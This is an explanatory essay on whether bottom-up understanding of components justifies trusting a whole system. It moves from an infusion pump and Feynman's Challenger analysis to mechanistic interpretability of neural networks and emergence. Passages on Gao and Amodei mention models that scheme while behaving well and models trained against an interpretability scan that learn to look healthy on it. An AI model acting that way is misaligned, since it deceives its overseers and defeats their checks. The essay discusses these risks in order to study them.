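# Can understanding a system's parts justify trust in the whole?

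## What it means to trust a whole because of its parts

Engineers often ask people to rely on a machine because the engineers understand what is inside it. They study the materials, then the components, then how the components connect, and from this they derive what the finished machine will do. This is called a bottom-up explanation, and it is partly why aircraft engines, bridges and computer chips have a good reputation. Some AI researchers are now attempting the same with neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers. Philosophers, computer scientists and engineers disagree about how much reason such an explanation gives people to depend on the whole system.

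An infusion pump is a bedside device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose its maker understands every motor, roller, tube and circuit board in the pump. She shows a hospital the drawings and test results for each part and asks it to connect the pump to patients. The hospital has to decide whether her understanding of the parts is a good reason to do so.

### Confidence, reliance and justified trust

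The nurses may feel confident after her presentation, and the hospital may start using the pump, but neither would show whether the hospital is justified in using it.

*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, treats reliance as the behaviour that follows once a person has delegated a task, and notes that it can occur with little or no trust. A nurse may doubt the pump and use it anyway because the ward has no other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some extra factor, which is why a friend can betray someone but a broken alarm clock can only disappoint them. By that standard nobody trusts a pump, but writers on machines use the word more loosely. For the hospital, the relevant notion of justified trust is reliance on a system for a stated task, with evidence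 good enough to warrant that reliance.

That definition limits justified trust to a stated task. Good evidence that the pump delivers saline at 5 millilitres an hour on a ward is not yet evidence that it will do the same with blood or in a helicopter. The *Trust* entry distinguishes trust based on good evidence from trust in something trustworthy, and either can occur without the other. A careful hospital can still receive the one defective pump in the batch, and a hospital that relied on a brochure can happen to get a good one.

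*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) offers a sharper way to tell good grounds for trust from bad ones. It counts trust as warranted only if the trust would change when the system's actual ability changed. In the paper's example, a user trusts an AI model because its interface looks polished. Good interfaces and good models often go together, because well-funded teams tend to produce both. But if someone secretly made the model worse, the interface would look the same and the user would trust it just as much. The user's trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good. The paper proposes an experiment to test for this, which measures people's trust, degrades or improves the model, and then measures their trust again.

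Explanations need this test as much as interfaces do. Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* warns that an explanation sometimes leads people to rely on a model even when the model is wrong. We can therefore ask whether the pump maker's tour would have gone differently if the factory had fitted the tube badly. If every component would still have passed inspection, the tour was no evidence against that fault, though it may have raised the hospital's confidence.

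### The four-premise argument

To get from the components to the pump, the maker needs an argument, and she usually leaves most of it unspoken. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The parts behave as she describes them.
2. They connect as she describes.
3. A composition rule covers the case. A composition rule is a rule for working out what is true of the whole from facts about the parts and how they connect.
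4. The conditions of use match the ones she assumed.

If all four hold, the hospital can trust the whole for the stated task.

Suppose each turn of the roller pushes 0.1 millilitres along the tube and the motor makes 50 turns an hour. The composition rule is multiplication, which gives 5 millilitres an hour. This prediction can fail in four ways. A worn roller may push only 0.09 millilitres per turn, so the patient gets 4.5 millilitres an hour. The rollers may be fine, but a technician has threaded the tube through the wrong channel. The parts and assembly may both be fine, but the motor runs so fast that the tube has no time to spring back between turns, and simple multiplication no longer gives the right answer. Or everything may be as the maker said, but she tested the pump with water and the nurse has hung a bag of something thicker.

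Of the four, the composition rule is the easiest to overlook, because for familiar properties it is so obvious that nobody states it. For example, the pump's weight is the sum of its parts' weights. Its steady flow of 5 millilitres an hour is an emergent property, meaning one that depends on how the parts are organised and that no part has alone, but an easy rule covers it too. Emergence by itself therefore doesn't defeat the argument. The argument fails when there is no rule, or when the rule is applied outside its range.

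The same weak points turn up in very simple AI systems. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), considers linear models, which multiply each input by a number and add up the results. The number that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also takes account of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Describing that number on its own is therefore of little use, even though its meaning seems plain. Lipton also retells a case from Caruana and colleagues that shows why conditions of use matter. Their model predicted deaths from pneumonia, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risk, presumably because doctors had been treating those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care might withdraw the treatment that had made the prediction true.

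People who reject the conclusion of the four-premise argument usually dispute one premise or offer a replacement for it. With neural networks, an earlier problem is that it is not obvious what the parts are.

### Three things "first principles" can mean

Someone who claims to understand an AI system "from first principles" may mean that they understand the physics and electronics of the computer, the mathematics of the network's architecture and training, or the parts the network learned. A person can understand one of these without understanding the others.

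Engineers understand how a computer chip works from the silicon upward. A transistor is a switch, a handful of transistors make a logic gate, and enough gates make a circuit that multiplies and adds. But the same chip can run a neural network, a spreadsheet or a video game, so understanding the chip is not enough to tell a safe program from a dangerous one.

A neural network is a very large formula whose numbers a computer adjusts using examples. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to produce one number. One common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs 3 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.5. With inputs 1 and 1, the total is −0.5, so it outputs zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding later ones,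 and the overall arrangement is called the network's architecture. In a language model, the inputs represent a stretch of text, and the outputs give a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. Language models also have other components, such as attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, but these are ordinary arithmetic too.

Training sets the weights. They start out random. The training program runs the network on an example, scores how far the output falls from the desired one, and works out for each weight how a slight change would affect that error. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

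new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

This is gradient descent, and the program repeats it over an enormous number of examples. No programmer chooses the final weights or writes down a rule for telling a cat from a car. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

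A person can therefore know the electronics and the mathematics completely and know hardly anything about what the network learned. She has every weight and can compute the output for any input, repeat the run exactly, and change any number inside to see what happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare her to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. But she doesn't know the method the network uses to get from question to answer. They borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. For a neural network, researchers know essentially everything about the machinery but don't know most of the algorithm.

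We know the training rule completely only in the sense that we can write it down and run it. We can't predict where training will lead, and if we could, the learned parts would be much less of a puzzle. Lipton points out that for a linear model, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, but that deep learning offers no such guarantee.

People disagree about how much of the learned part anyone understands. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models is understood. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because one can label many neurons and still have little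 idea what they compute together.

### Neurons, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to fill this gap by identifying the internal parts of a trained network and how they interact. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) traces the name to the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The four-premise argument requires knowing roughly these things about a system's parts and connections.

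The neuron seems the natural part to start with. Researchers feed the network many inputs and note which ones make a given neuron's output large. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bills and colleagues automated this in 2023 by having GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons in the smaller GPT-2, such as one that activates for military words. Such a description gives us knowledge of a learned part that we could not get from the neuron's formula, which differs from its neighbours' only in the weights.

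Many neurons were hard to describe this way. One in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's output alter the model's behaviour on each of those things. An engineer who had labelled this neuron "cat detector" would have got the premise about parts wrong, and might have noticed only when the neuron responded to a car. Cammarata, who worked on the early studies of InceptionV1, now thinks the field misread such cases.

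Because neurons can be polysemantic, researchers turned to another unit, the feature. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that stands for something, such as a word or a curved line. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, its activity at any moment is a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in that space, which may involve a single neuron or hundreds of them. A circuit is a small set of connected network parts that researchers think performs one task. In an image model, for instance, features that detect curves feed into features that detect more complicated shapes.

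Directions are harder to find than neurons, since there are endlessly many to choose from. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first one's activity as a few active features at a time. In *Methodological disaster zone*, the Stanford researcher Chris Potts explains the idea. The autoencoder converts the activity x into a much longer list of numbers h, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum:

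x ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Each d is a candidate feature direction, and each h is that feature's current strength. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately with few non-zero entries. If this works, a person can tell what the network is representing from the few active features.

This makes the explanation harder to trust, because its parts now come from the second network and somebody has to show that the first one really uses them. Researchers call this faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what actually produces the system's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi insist that matching outputs is not enough, because two quite different procedures can give the same answers on every example anyone has tried. They want the intermediate steps to match as well. Partly for this reason, researchers have returned to treating neurons as parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues,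 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, are among several groups who argued in 2026 that at least some neurons are usable for this purpose.

### Four positions

Views on this question fall roughly into four camps. The first holds that trust comes from building up from well-understood parts, as Feynman described for aircraft engines in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident. The second, most directly opposed to the first, holds that understanding the parts can leave the whole unexplained. It cites the transistor argument, that a person can understand every transistor and wire in a computer and still not understand the network running on it. In the third camp, Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that a record of behaviour is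 enough. This view is compatible with Jacovi and colleagues' idea of trust as a contract about what a system will do. The fourth camp wants standards of interpretability that do not start from the parts. It prefers top-down explanation, which begins with the behaviour or large-scale organisation of the whole and goes to lower levels only as needed.

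## The view that trust is built up from well-understood parts

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In his appendix to its report, he tried to explain why NASA's managers had so much more faith in the shuttle than its engineers did, and he made a strong engineering case for starting from the parts.

### Building an engine from the materials up

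Feynman writes that makers of military and civilian aircraft engines usually follow a "component system", or bottom-up design. They start with the materials, testing metal in experimental rigs to learn what it can withstand before anyone designs a turbine blade. With that knowledge they design larger parts, such as bearings, and test each one separately, correcting faults and testing again. This is fairly cheap because a failed test may ruin a bearing but not a whole engine. They then work up to the complete engine. It has a good chance of running, and if it fails they can usually find out why, because they already know how its materials and parts fail.

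NASA took the opposite approach with the Shuttle's main engine. According to Feynman, its engineers designed and assembled the engine all at once, with little preliminary study of materials and components, and looked for causes when the finished engine gave trouble. Cracks in the blades of one pump show why finding causes this way is hard. The cause might have been a flaw in the metal, the oxygen around it, the heat stress of starting and stopping, or vibration at certain speeds. A test rig can vary these one at a time, but in a running engine they all act together, and finding out how a crack becomes a fracture may mean destroying the whole engine. Even a correct diagnosis may not help much, because a fix such as reshaping the turbine housing may require redesigning everything around it. Feynman concludes that "without detailed understanding, confidence can not be attained."

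That sentence overstates the method he describes. In the component system, engineers run the whole engine to see whether it is safe, rather than deducing this from their knowledge of bearings and blades. In the four-premise argument, the rig tests support the premise that the parts behave as described, and the full engine test checks whether they combine as the engineers expected.

Feynman is more explicit about this when he discusses the Shuttle's flight software, which he admired. Programmers checked each new line of code, then each module, then the complete system. A separate group then tested the finished product as a suspicious customer would. Unexpected errors had turned up at that stage only about six times in the software's history. Even so, the rule was to judge flight safety solely by the software's performance in those final tests, however careful the earlier work had been. When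 managers suggested cutting the tests to save money, Feynman objected that a small change in one part of a program can cause errors in another.

### What a run of successes leaves out

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while the working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Feynman points out that if the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

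Officials often defended a known fault by saying that earlier flights had survived it. Feynman compares this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The Shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight, but those successes were weak evidence of safety. Even if the risk on each flight was 1 in 100, a thousand times what the managers believed, the chance of 24 successes in a row was about 79% (0.99²⁴).

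Feynman's main example was the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid-fuel boosters. Hot gas was not supposed to erode them at all, but on one earlier flight it had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of the radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge, which engineers build with a safety factor to cover unexpected loads and hidden weaknesses. If ordinary traffic cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, and the uncracked two-thirds can't be counted as a safety margin because nobody knows what will stop the crack.

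NASA also had an equation for the erosion. It began with reasonable physics for the heat that a jet of gas delivered to the ring, and then assumed that

erosion = constant × heat^0.58

The exponent came from a line fitted to data on a similar material. According to the formula, doubling the heat increases the erosion by about half. But some data points were twice the value given by the line and others were half, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unremarkable. The strength of the jet depended on unpredictable holes in a layer of putty, and gas could leak past a ring that had hardly eroded. Feynman objected less to fitting the curve than to believing its predictions.

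The main engines had a somewhat better record. In about 250,000 seconds of running they had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, and 13 of those failures came in the first half. Feynman credits the engineers with real progress, then supposes that the next 250,000 seconds will bring one more unexpected failure. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so that is one failure in 500 engine-missions, before adding the risk from faults that engineers knew about and had not fixed. Other estimates of the engine risk were 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant, 1 in 300 from NASA's own engineers, 1 in 10,000 from the manufacturer's engineers, and 1 in 100,000 from NASA's managers.

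Meanwhile, the rule for certifying the engines was getting looser. It originally required two sample engines to run for twice the permitted time without failing. NASA later applied it to components, since engineers kept replacing major parts. In one set of turbine blades, cracks were first seen at 1,375 seconds, adjusted to full power. Under the rule, the limit should have been half that, about 690 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375. Defenders of this limit called it cautious because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and half of that is 1,900. But two other turbines that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them. The cracks seen at 1,375 seconds could also have formed earlier, since the previous inspection had been at 1,100.

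Finally, officials proposed counting a cracked blade as a failure only if it broke. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Feynman concedes that this "may in fact be true", since cracks might always grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he wants to know how anyone established it.

He took track records seriously. He thought well of the range safety officer, Louis Ullian, who had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. People can learn a good deal from a record like that even if they can't explain each failure. But he rejected the inference that a system is safe because it has worked so far when nobody knows why it has worked, especially when there have been warning signs.

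### The engine manager's account

J.R. Thompson, who took charge of the main engine project for NASA in 1974, gave a different account of it in a 2005 lecture at MIT. NASA had planned to use something very like the component system, in which no pump or valve would go on to the next stage until it had passed its tests. But pressures in this engine reached 8,000 pounds per square inch, and test rigs that could reproduce them without an engine were enormous, late and extremely expensive. The plan sounded good in theory, Thompson said, but "It just didn't work." So NASA tested components and whole engines in parallel.

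Much of what followed supports Feynman's complaint about cost. Thompson counted 14 major engine explosions before the first flight in 1981. For about nine months, his team could hardly get a test past 2.35 seconds because the fuel pump's shaft began to wobble in overheated bearings. A small vortex was keeping coolant away from the bearings, and a metal paddle the size of a dime fixed the problem. Thompson admitted that it was sometimes hard to tell whether the engine or one of its components was at fault.

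Even so, Thompson believed that these tests were what made the engine trustworthy. The policy was to run the engine until something broke, learn the limit, and stay well short of it. Engineers estimated the blades' rate of cracking from earlier runs, and deliberately began some certification tests with cracked blades. Feynman thought officials were redefining failure, but Thompson thought the team was finding out how much damage the engine could survive. They agreed about the O-rings, which Thompson criticized because nobody had tested one to failure on the ground.

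By the time of the lecture, the Shuttle had flown more than 100 times with three engines each time, and only one engine had shut down in flight, because of a faulty sensor. NASA's *A Defining Era* reports 3,244 engine tests at one site over 34 years, totaling more than 820,000 seconds of firing.

This record is consistent with Feynman's figure, since at a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, 300 engine-flights without a failure would happen about 55% of the time. But it counts against the idea that engineers must understand the parts before they can trust the whole. Thompson's team learned a great deal about blades and bearings by destroying complete engines. This was expensive, but it taught them why the engine held together and roughly where it would fail. Feynman thought NASA lacked that kind of understanding of the O-rings.

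Thompson had an advantage, though, because a pump explosion is obvious. People who make Feynman's argument about AI worry about faults that may not show up in a test at all.

### The same argument for neural networks

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that researchers should try to understand neural networks completely. One reason he gives is that this would help them diagnose problems. A programmer with a faulty program can print some of its values and guess at the cause, or use a debugger to pause the program and inspect its internal state. People who switch to the debugger often discover that they had been wrong about several things at once. Gao thinks that studying an AI model through its behaviour is like relying on the printed values, and that it works worst when two theories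 predict the same behaviour. For example, a well-behaved model can act the same way as one that is scheming, meaning that it behaves well for now in order to pursue a hidden aim later.

Comparing current interpretability tools to a debugger makes them sound better than they are. A debugger is useful because somebody wrote the program and named its variables. Interpretability researchers can read every number in a network, but they have to supply the names themselves.

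Gao's other reason is that understanding should outlast today's models. If nobody knows why a safety technique works, nobody knows when it will stop working. He compares using such a technique to fixing broken software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away. Feynman's point about the earlier Shuttle flights applies here to today's models.

His plan also goes from small to large. Encouraged by his team's work on sparse circuits, he hopes to produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, and to learn from it how to do the same for GPT-2. But GPT-1 is not a component of GPT-2, so this is less like testing the kind of bearing that will go into an engine and more like studying a small engine in the hope that large ones work the same way. What he learns from GPT-1 may carry over if networks of different sizes reuse the same internal patterns.

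Gao acknowledges that much work remains. In one kind of test, researchers write an explanation of when a feature becomes active, replace its real activity with what the explanation predicts, and check whether the network still performs as well. He wrote that every existing method scored exactly zero on the strictest tests his field could devise. He also says that full understanding may be impossible.

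In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) says that researchers who start with the question people care about, such as whether a model lies, and look inside for the answer tend to find what they expect. Suppose someone thinks that an image model contains a detector for dogs' heads. She trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activity of one layer, and it picks out dogs' heads very accurately. But that layer may only have detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head well, while the real detector is in the next layer. Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers to begin with circuits small enough that claims about them become mathematical questions. He hopes that researchers can eventually break down claims about the whole model into claims of that kind. Similarly, mathematicians rarely work directly from axioms, but they can go back to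 them when a result is in doubt.

People would like to establish that a model will *never* lie, but tests on a sample of inputs can't show that. Olah suggests that a list of all a model's features might make it possible to check everything the model could do. He calls the idea highly speculative, and it depends heavily on the list being complete.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants interpretability to work something like a medical scan. He thinks many of AI's risks arise because developers can't see why a model does what it does. He says that trying to detect deceit from a model's behaviour is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. He describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. Some of the successful teams used interpretability tools. Anthropic's stated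 goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, though Amodei himself bet on a dependable scan within five to ten years.

This is a weaker requirement than Gao's, since a doctor can find a tumour without being able to explain the brain. Even so, researchers had found only a small share of the concepts in a model. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share at about 3% at most. He also warns developers not to train models directly on what the scan shows, because a model might learn to look healthy on the scan, and the scan would no longer be an independent check. NASA kept its software testers separate from its programmers for a similar reason.

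### Laws of training instead of parts

Researchers can work up from first principles without looking for parts. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, start with the training rule, which is known exactly, and look for laws that describe its effect on a network as a whole. They consider a theory that follows every weight in a large model almost hopeless. Physicists faced a similar problem with gases, and found that pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law that can be used without following each molecule.

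One of their examples needs only a little algebra. Let w be the distance of a weight from its best value, and suppose the network's error is ½cw², where c measures how sharply the error curves. The slope is then cw, and one step of gradient descent with step size s turns w into

w − s × cw = (1 − sc)w

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − sc, where s is the step size and c is the curvature. If c is greater than 2/s, this multiplier is below −1 and every step overshoots by more than the last. With a step size of 0.1, the boundary is a curvature of 20. At a curvature of 25 the multiplier is −1.5, so a distance of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25. In experiments where networks train on all their examples at once, the sharpest curvature typically climbs until it is close to 2/s and then hovers there. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops climbing, but they can't yet say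 precisely why it climbs in realistic networks.

Another example is the scaling laws, which relate a model's final error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Each is a power law, like NASA's erosion formula, but fits its data far better than that formula did. Still, nobody can yet derive the exponents in realistic cases, and nobody can tell from a fitted exponent where the curve will stop holding. Simon and colleagues list this among their open problems. They also want the finished theory to specify where it breaks down.

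Such a theory probably wouldn't justify trust in a particular model on its own. It is meant to predict average behaviour accurately, not to guarantee anything about the worst case, and Olah's "never lie" is a claim about the worst case. A law could predict a model's average error to three decimal places without helping anyone find the one request in a million that makes the model do something terrible. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and think their theory could support interpretability. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that a network builds complicated computations out of simpler modules, and a theory of training might show when that is true. This matters a great deal to the four-premise argument, because a composition rule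 for circuits is of little use if the network doesn't compose them.

In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) hopes that theory will eventually let developers choose training data to produce a model with specified values, much as materials scientists design a substance with specified properties. His precedent is the steam engine, which inventors improved by tinkering. After a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee called for wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, decades before there was a theory of heat. Hoogland takes this history as a reason to start on the theory of AI now, but it also shows that people could recommend sensible precautions long before they had the theory.

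### How much detail can anyone hold?

A commenter on Gao's post raises the main difficulty for the ambitious version of this view. If "full understanding" means that some person could answer any question about the model, the obstacle is that a large model has absorbed more detail about the world than any human can hold. Even if she could take as long as she liked over each question and look up only the relevant parts, she would still have to show that nothing she left out would overturn her answer, and for that she would need the rest of the detail.

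A researcher might find the circuit that makes a model refuse to help build a weapon, and understand it perfectly. To claim that the model will refuse, she also has to show that no other circuit in the entire network overrides this one, for example when someone makes the request in Portuguese verse. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) raises the related worry that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp.

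Engineers can trust a jet engine without tracking every atom in it because they have tested the metal. They know how strong it is and how much samples vary, and they leave a safety margin, so any harm from the atoms they ignore stays within limits they have measured. Nobody yet has comparable limits on what the unexamined parts of a large neural network can do.

As another fallback, the commenter suggests that good partial arguments might still be much sturdier than the alternatives, but is less hopeful about this than before. When researchers switch off one component, others sometimes compensate for it, and some attention heads counteract the rest of the network's effect on the answer. Both make it hard to tell how much a part matters by removing it. The commenter adds that anyone who settles for partial arguments has more or less adopted the pragmatic approach, as Google DeepMind's interpretability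 team had already done. The commenter still wants much of the ambitious research to continue, partly because it is more likely to carry over to future systems.

Amodei would reply that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance helps people diagnose more problems. This is a good reply about finding faults, because a scan that covers 3% of a model may well reveal something alarming that developers can act on. But such a scan is a poor basis for declaring the model free of faults. Simon and colleagues make a similar point about theory, that "local theories" of small pieces of deep learning already help engineers choose settings for large models. Partial theories are therefore useful, but being able to train a model efficiently is different from being able to trust it.

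Partial understanding might be more useful for a narrow task. Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether each small region of possible inputs could have its own explanation, with no single explanation covering them all. If so, a hospital that used a model only on routine chest X-rays might need to understand only how the model handles those. But it would also need a reliable way to notice when an image fell outside that region, which is the fourth premise again.

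The other reply is that people won't have to do all this work themselves. A third commenter thinks that AI may automate much of it, and that a research agenda is promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. This partly answers the objection about detail, because a machine could search every part of a network for exceptions that people don't have time to look for. But Olah asks why anyone should trust the auditing AI. If it shares the faults of the model it is examining, both may fail together. He would prefer people to do the analysis themselves if that proves possible. As a compromise, he suggests that AI could speed up the work while people verify the important steps. To do that, they need checks that don't require trusting the auditor. Gao's substitution test is a candidate, since people can run it on an explanation regardless of who or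 what wrote it.

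## The view that understood parts can leave the whole unexplained

Gao and Olah hope that researchers who understand enough of a network's parts will come to understand the whole network. The most direct objection starts from the computer the network runs on, which people already understand from the bottom up.

### The transistor argument

Imagine a programmer who has learned how computers work at every level.

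1. She understands how a transistor works as a switch.
2. She knows how to wire transistors into a processor and a memory.
3. She can write machine code for that processor, and a compiler, which translates a language such as Python into machine code.
4. She can write a neural network in Python from scratch, train it and run it.
5. So she understands all the pieces of the system and how they connect.
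6. Yet she doesn't understand what is going on inside the trained network.
7. Therefore someone can understand all the pieces of a system, and how they connect, without understanding the whole.

This counterexample refutes the claim that understanding always carries over from parts to wholes, but it doesn't show that understanding never does. The argument depends on several cases where it does, since the programmer came to understand processors through transistors and compilers through processors. She gets stuck only at the last step, from running the training program to knowing what it produced.

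A defender of the bottom-up approach can dispute the fifth line by arguing that the features and circuits the network learned are parts too, and that the programmer is missing these parts because she has never studied them. I think this objection is fair. The argument then has to be made again for features and circuits, where it is only a warning, because nobody yet has a full set of understood circuits to try to put together.

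People who make this argument mean it as a warning about small pieces. Nobody thinks a chatbot is safe because its transistors are, but some researchers have talked of hiring thousands of people to interpret one small circuit each, or of dividing a hard task among many AI helpers so that a person can check every fragment. Suppose a million inspectors each watch one logic gate while a program runs, and each correctly reports that the gate did nothing suspicious. The program could still have emptied a bank account, and the reports together would not reveal the theft.

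The difficulty also grows with the number of parts. Ten circuits form 45 pairs that might interact, and ten thousand form almost 50 million, not counting groups of three or more. Most of those pairs may not interact, but someone still has to find out which ones do.

The usual reply is that people routinely build enormous systems out of parts they understand. A chip factory has billions of components, and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code. Supporters of this reply agree that understanding doesn't automatically carry over from the parts to the whole, but they see that as a problem for a large, well-coordinated engineering project to solve. They worry more that equally powerful systems that nobody understands might be easier to build. Sceptics answer that we understand such systems well enough to run them but not to give firm guarantees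 about them. Linux developers still find security holes in the kernel.

Operating systems and trained networks also come about differently. Operating system developers deliberately keep the connections between parts narrow, so that someone can save a file without knowing how the disk works. Gradient descent changes weights only to reduce error, so any clean boundaries between a trained network's circuits are a by-product. Linux is therefore good evidence that people can build a large system that can be understood through its parts, but weak evidence that training produces one.

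### Why knowing the laws may not be enough

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few basic laws. But he rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis, that someone who knows those laws can work out everything else from them.

Anderson's simplest example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to slip through the triangle of hydrogens, which turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. In its steady state, the molecule is therefore an equal mixture of the two pyramids. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of the rate, and phosphorus trifluoride doesn't flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, keeps its shape. The same laws govern all these molecules, but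 a chemist who wants to understand sugar has to ignore flipping and treat the molecule's shape as fixed.

Anderson challenged his readers to predict from quantum mechanics that an ammonia molecule flips, without first picturing its pyramid shape. He thought that each level of organisation needs new concepts, and that finding them takes as much creativity as finding the basic laws did. Similarly, the programmer in the transistor argument has all the numbers in the network but may lack the concepts to make sense of them.

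His most striking case is superconductivity, in which some materials carry electricity without resistance. Physicists had every law they needed for about 30 years before they explained it. Since they did eventually explain it, the case is evidence that explaining a whole from its parts can be very hard, not that it is impossible. He was more pessimistic about science in general, writing that "Synthesis is expected to be all but impossible", and he doubted that we could learn much else about living things and cultures from the physics of simple matter.

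Anderson was much more hopeful about working downwards, from the whole to its parts. The explanation of superconductivity helped Brian Josephson discover a new electrical effect, and biochemistry had transformed the study of genes. By analogy, Anderson's essay gives some reason to hope that researchers can start with a behaviour they have noticed in a network and find the circuits behind it, but reason to doubt that they can list the circuits first and deduce the behaviour.

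### When the only derivation is a simulation

Anderson's history leaves open whether a cleverer physicist could have gone straight from the laws to the superconductor. In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) describes a kind of case in which cleverness would not help. He calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules one step at a time and seeing what happens. Such a property isn't mysterious, because the parts still determine it. The steady flow of the infusion pump isn't weakly emergent, because it can be calculated by multiplying two numbers, which is quicker than following the roller through every turn.

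Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three living neighbours. The glider, a pattern of five cells, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone who knows this can immediately predict that an undisturbed glider will move 100 cells in 400 steps.

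Another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, spreads outward, leaving debris and sending off gliders. Nobody knew a way to find out whether it would grow forever except to run it, and it settled down after 1,103 steps. Both patterns are tiny and follow the same rules, but only the glider has a known shortcut for predicting what it will do.

For Bedau, a property is weakly emergent only if there is no shortcut to simulating the system, whether or not anyone has looked for one. Even a being with unlimited calculating power would have to run the simulation, though it would finish faster than we would. Bedau distinguishes these properties from ones that can be derived without simulation, but only in more steps than any human could grasp. The distinction matters for the hope that AI will automate interpretability. An AI researcher might manage a derivation that is too long for people, but it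 would still have to simulate the system to derive a weakly emergent property.

For a neural network, applying the rules of the parts step by step just means running the network. If a dangerous behaviour were weakly emergent, it could still be derived from the parts, but deriving it would be the same as testing the network.

Computer scientists have a closely related idea, computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if the fastest way to learn its state after a million steps is to work through all of them. Planetary orbits are reducible, since astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far into the future without waiting for it to get there. Stephen Wolfram, who developed the idea, thinks irreducibility explains why so many complex systems are hard to predict. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he also connects it to how neural networks learn.

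### Does irreducibility defeat interpretability?

Peter Park thinks that understanding a system's parts might still leave the whole unexplained. In *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), he argues that large neural networks are more like living systems than like planets. Ecologists often can't predict what an invasive species will do, because so many organisms interact, nobody can list in advance which features of the surroundings will matter, and the newcomer creates new situations. Park expects the same of a very capable AI acting in the world. If he is right, the quickest way to learn what it will do in an environment is to run it in that exact environment, not to study its circuits.

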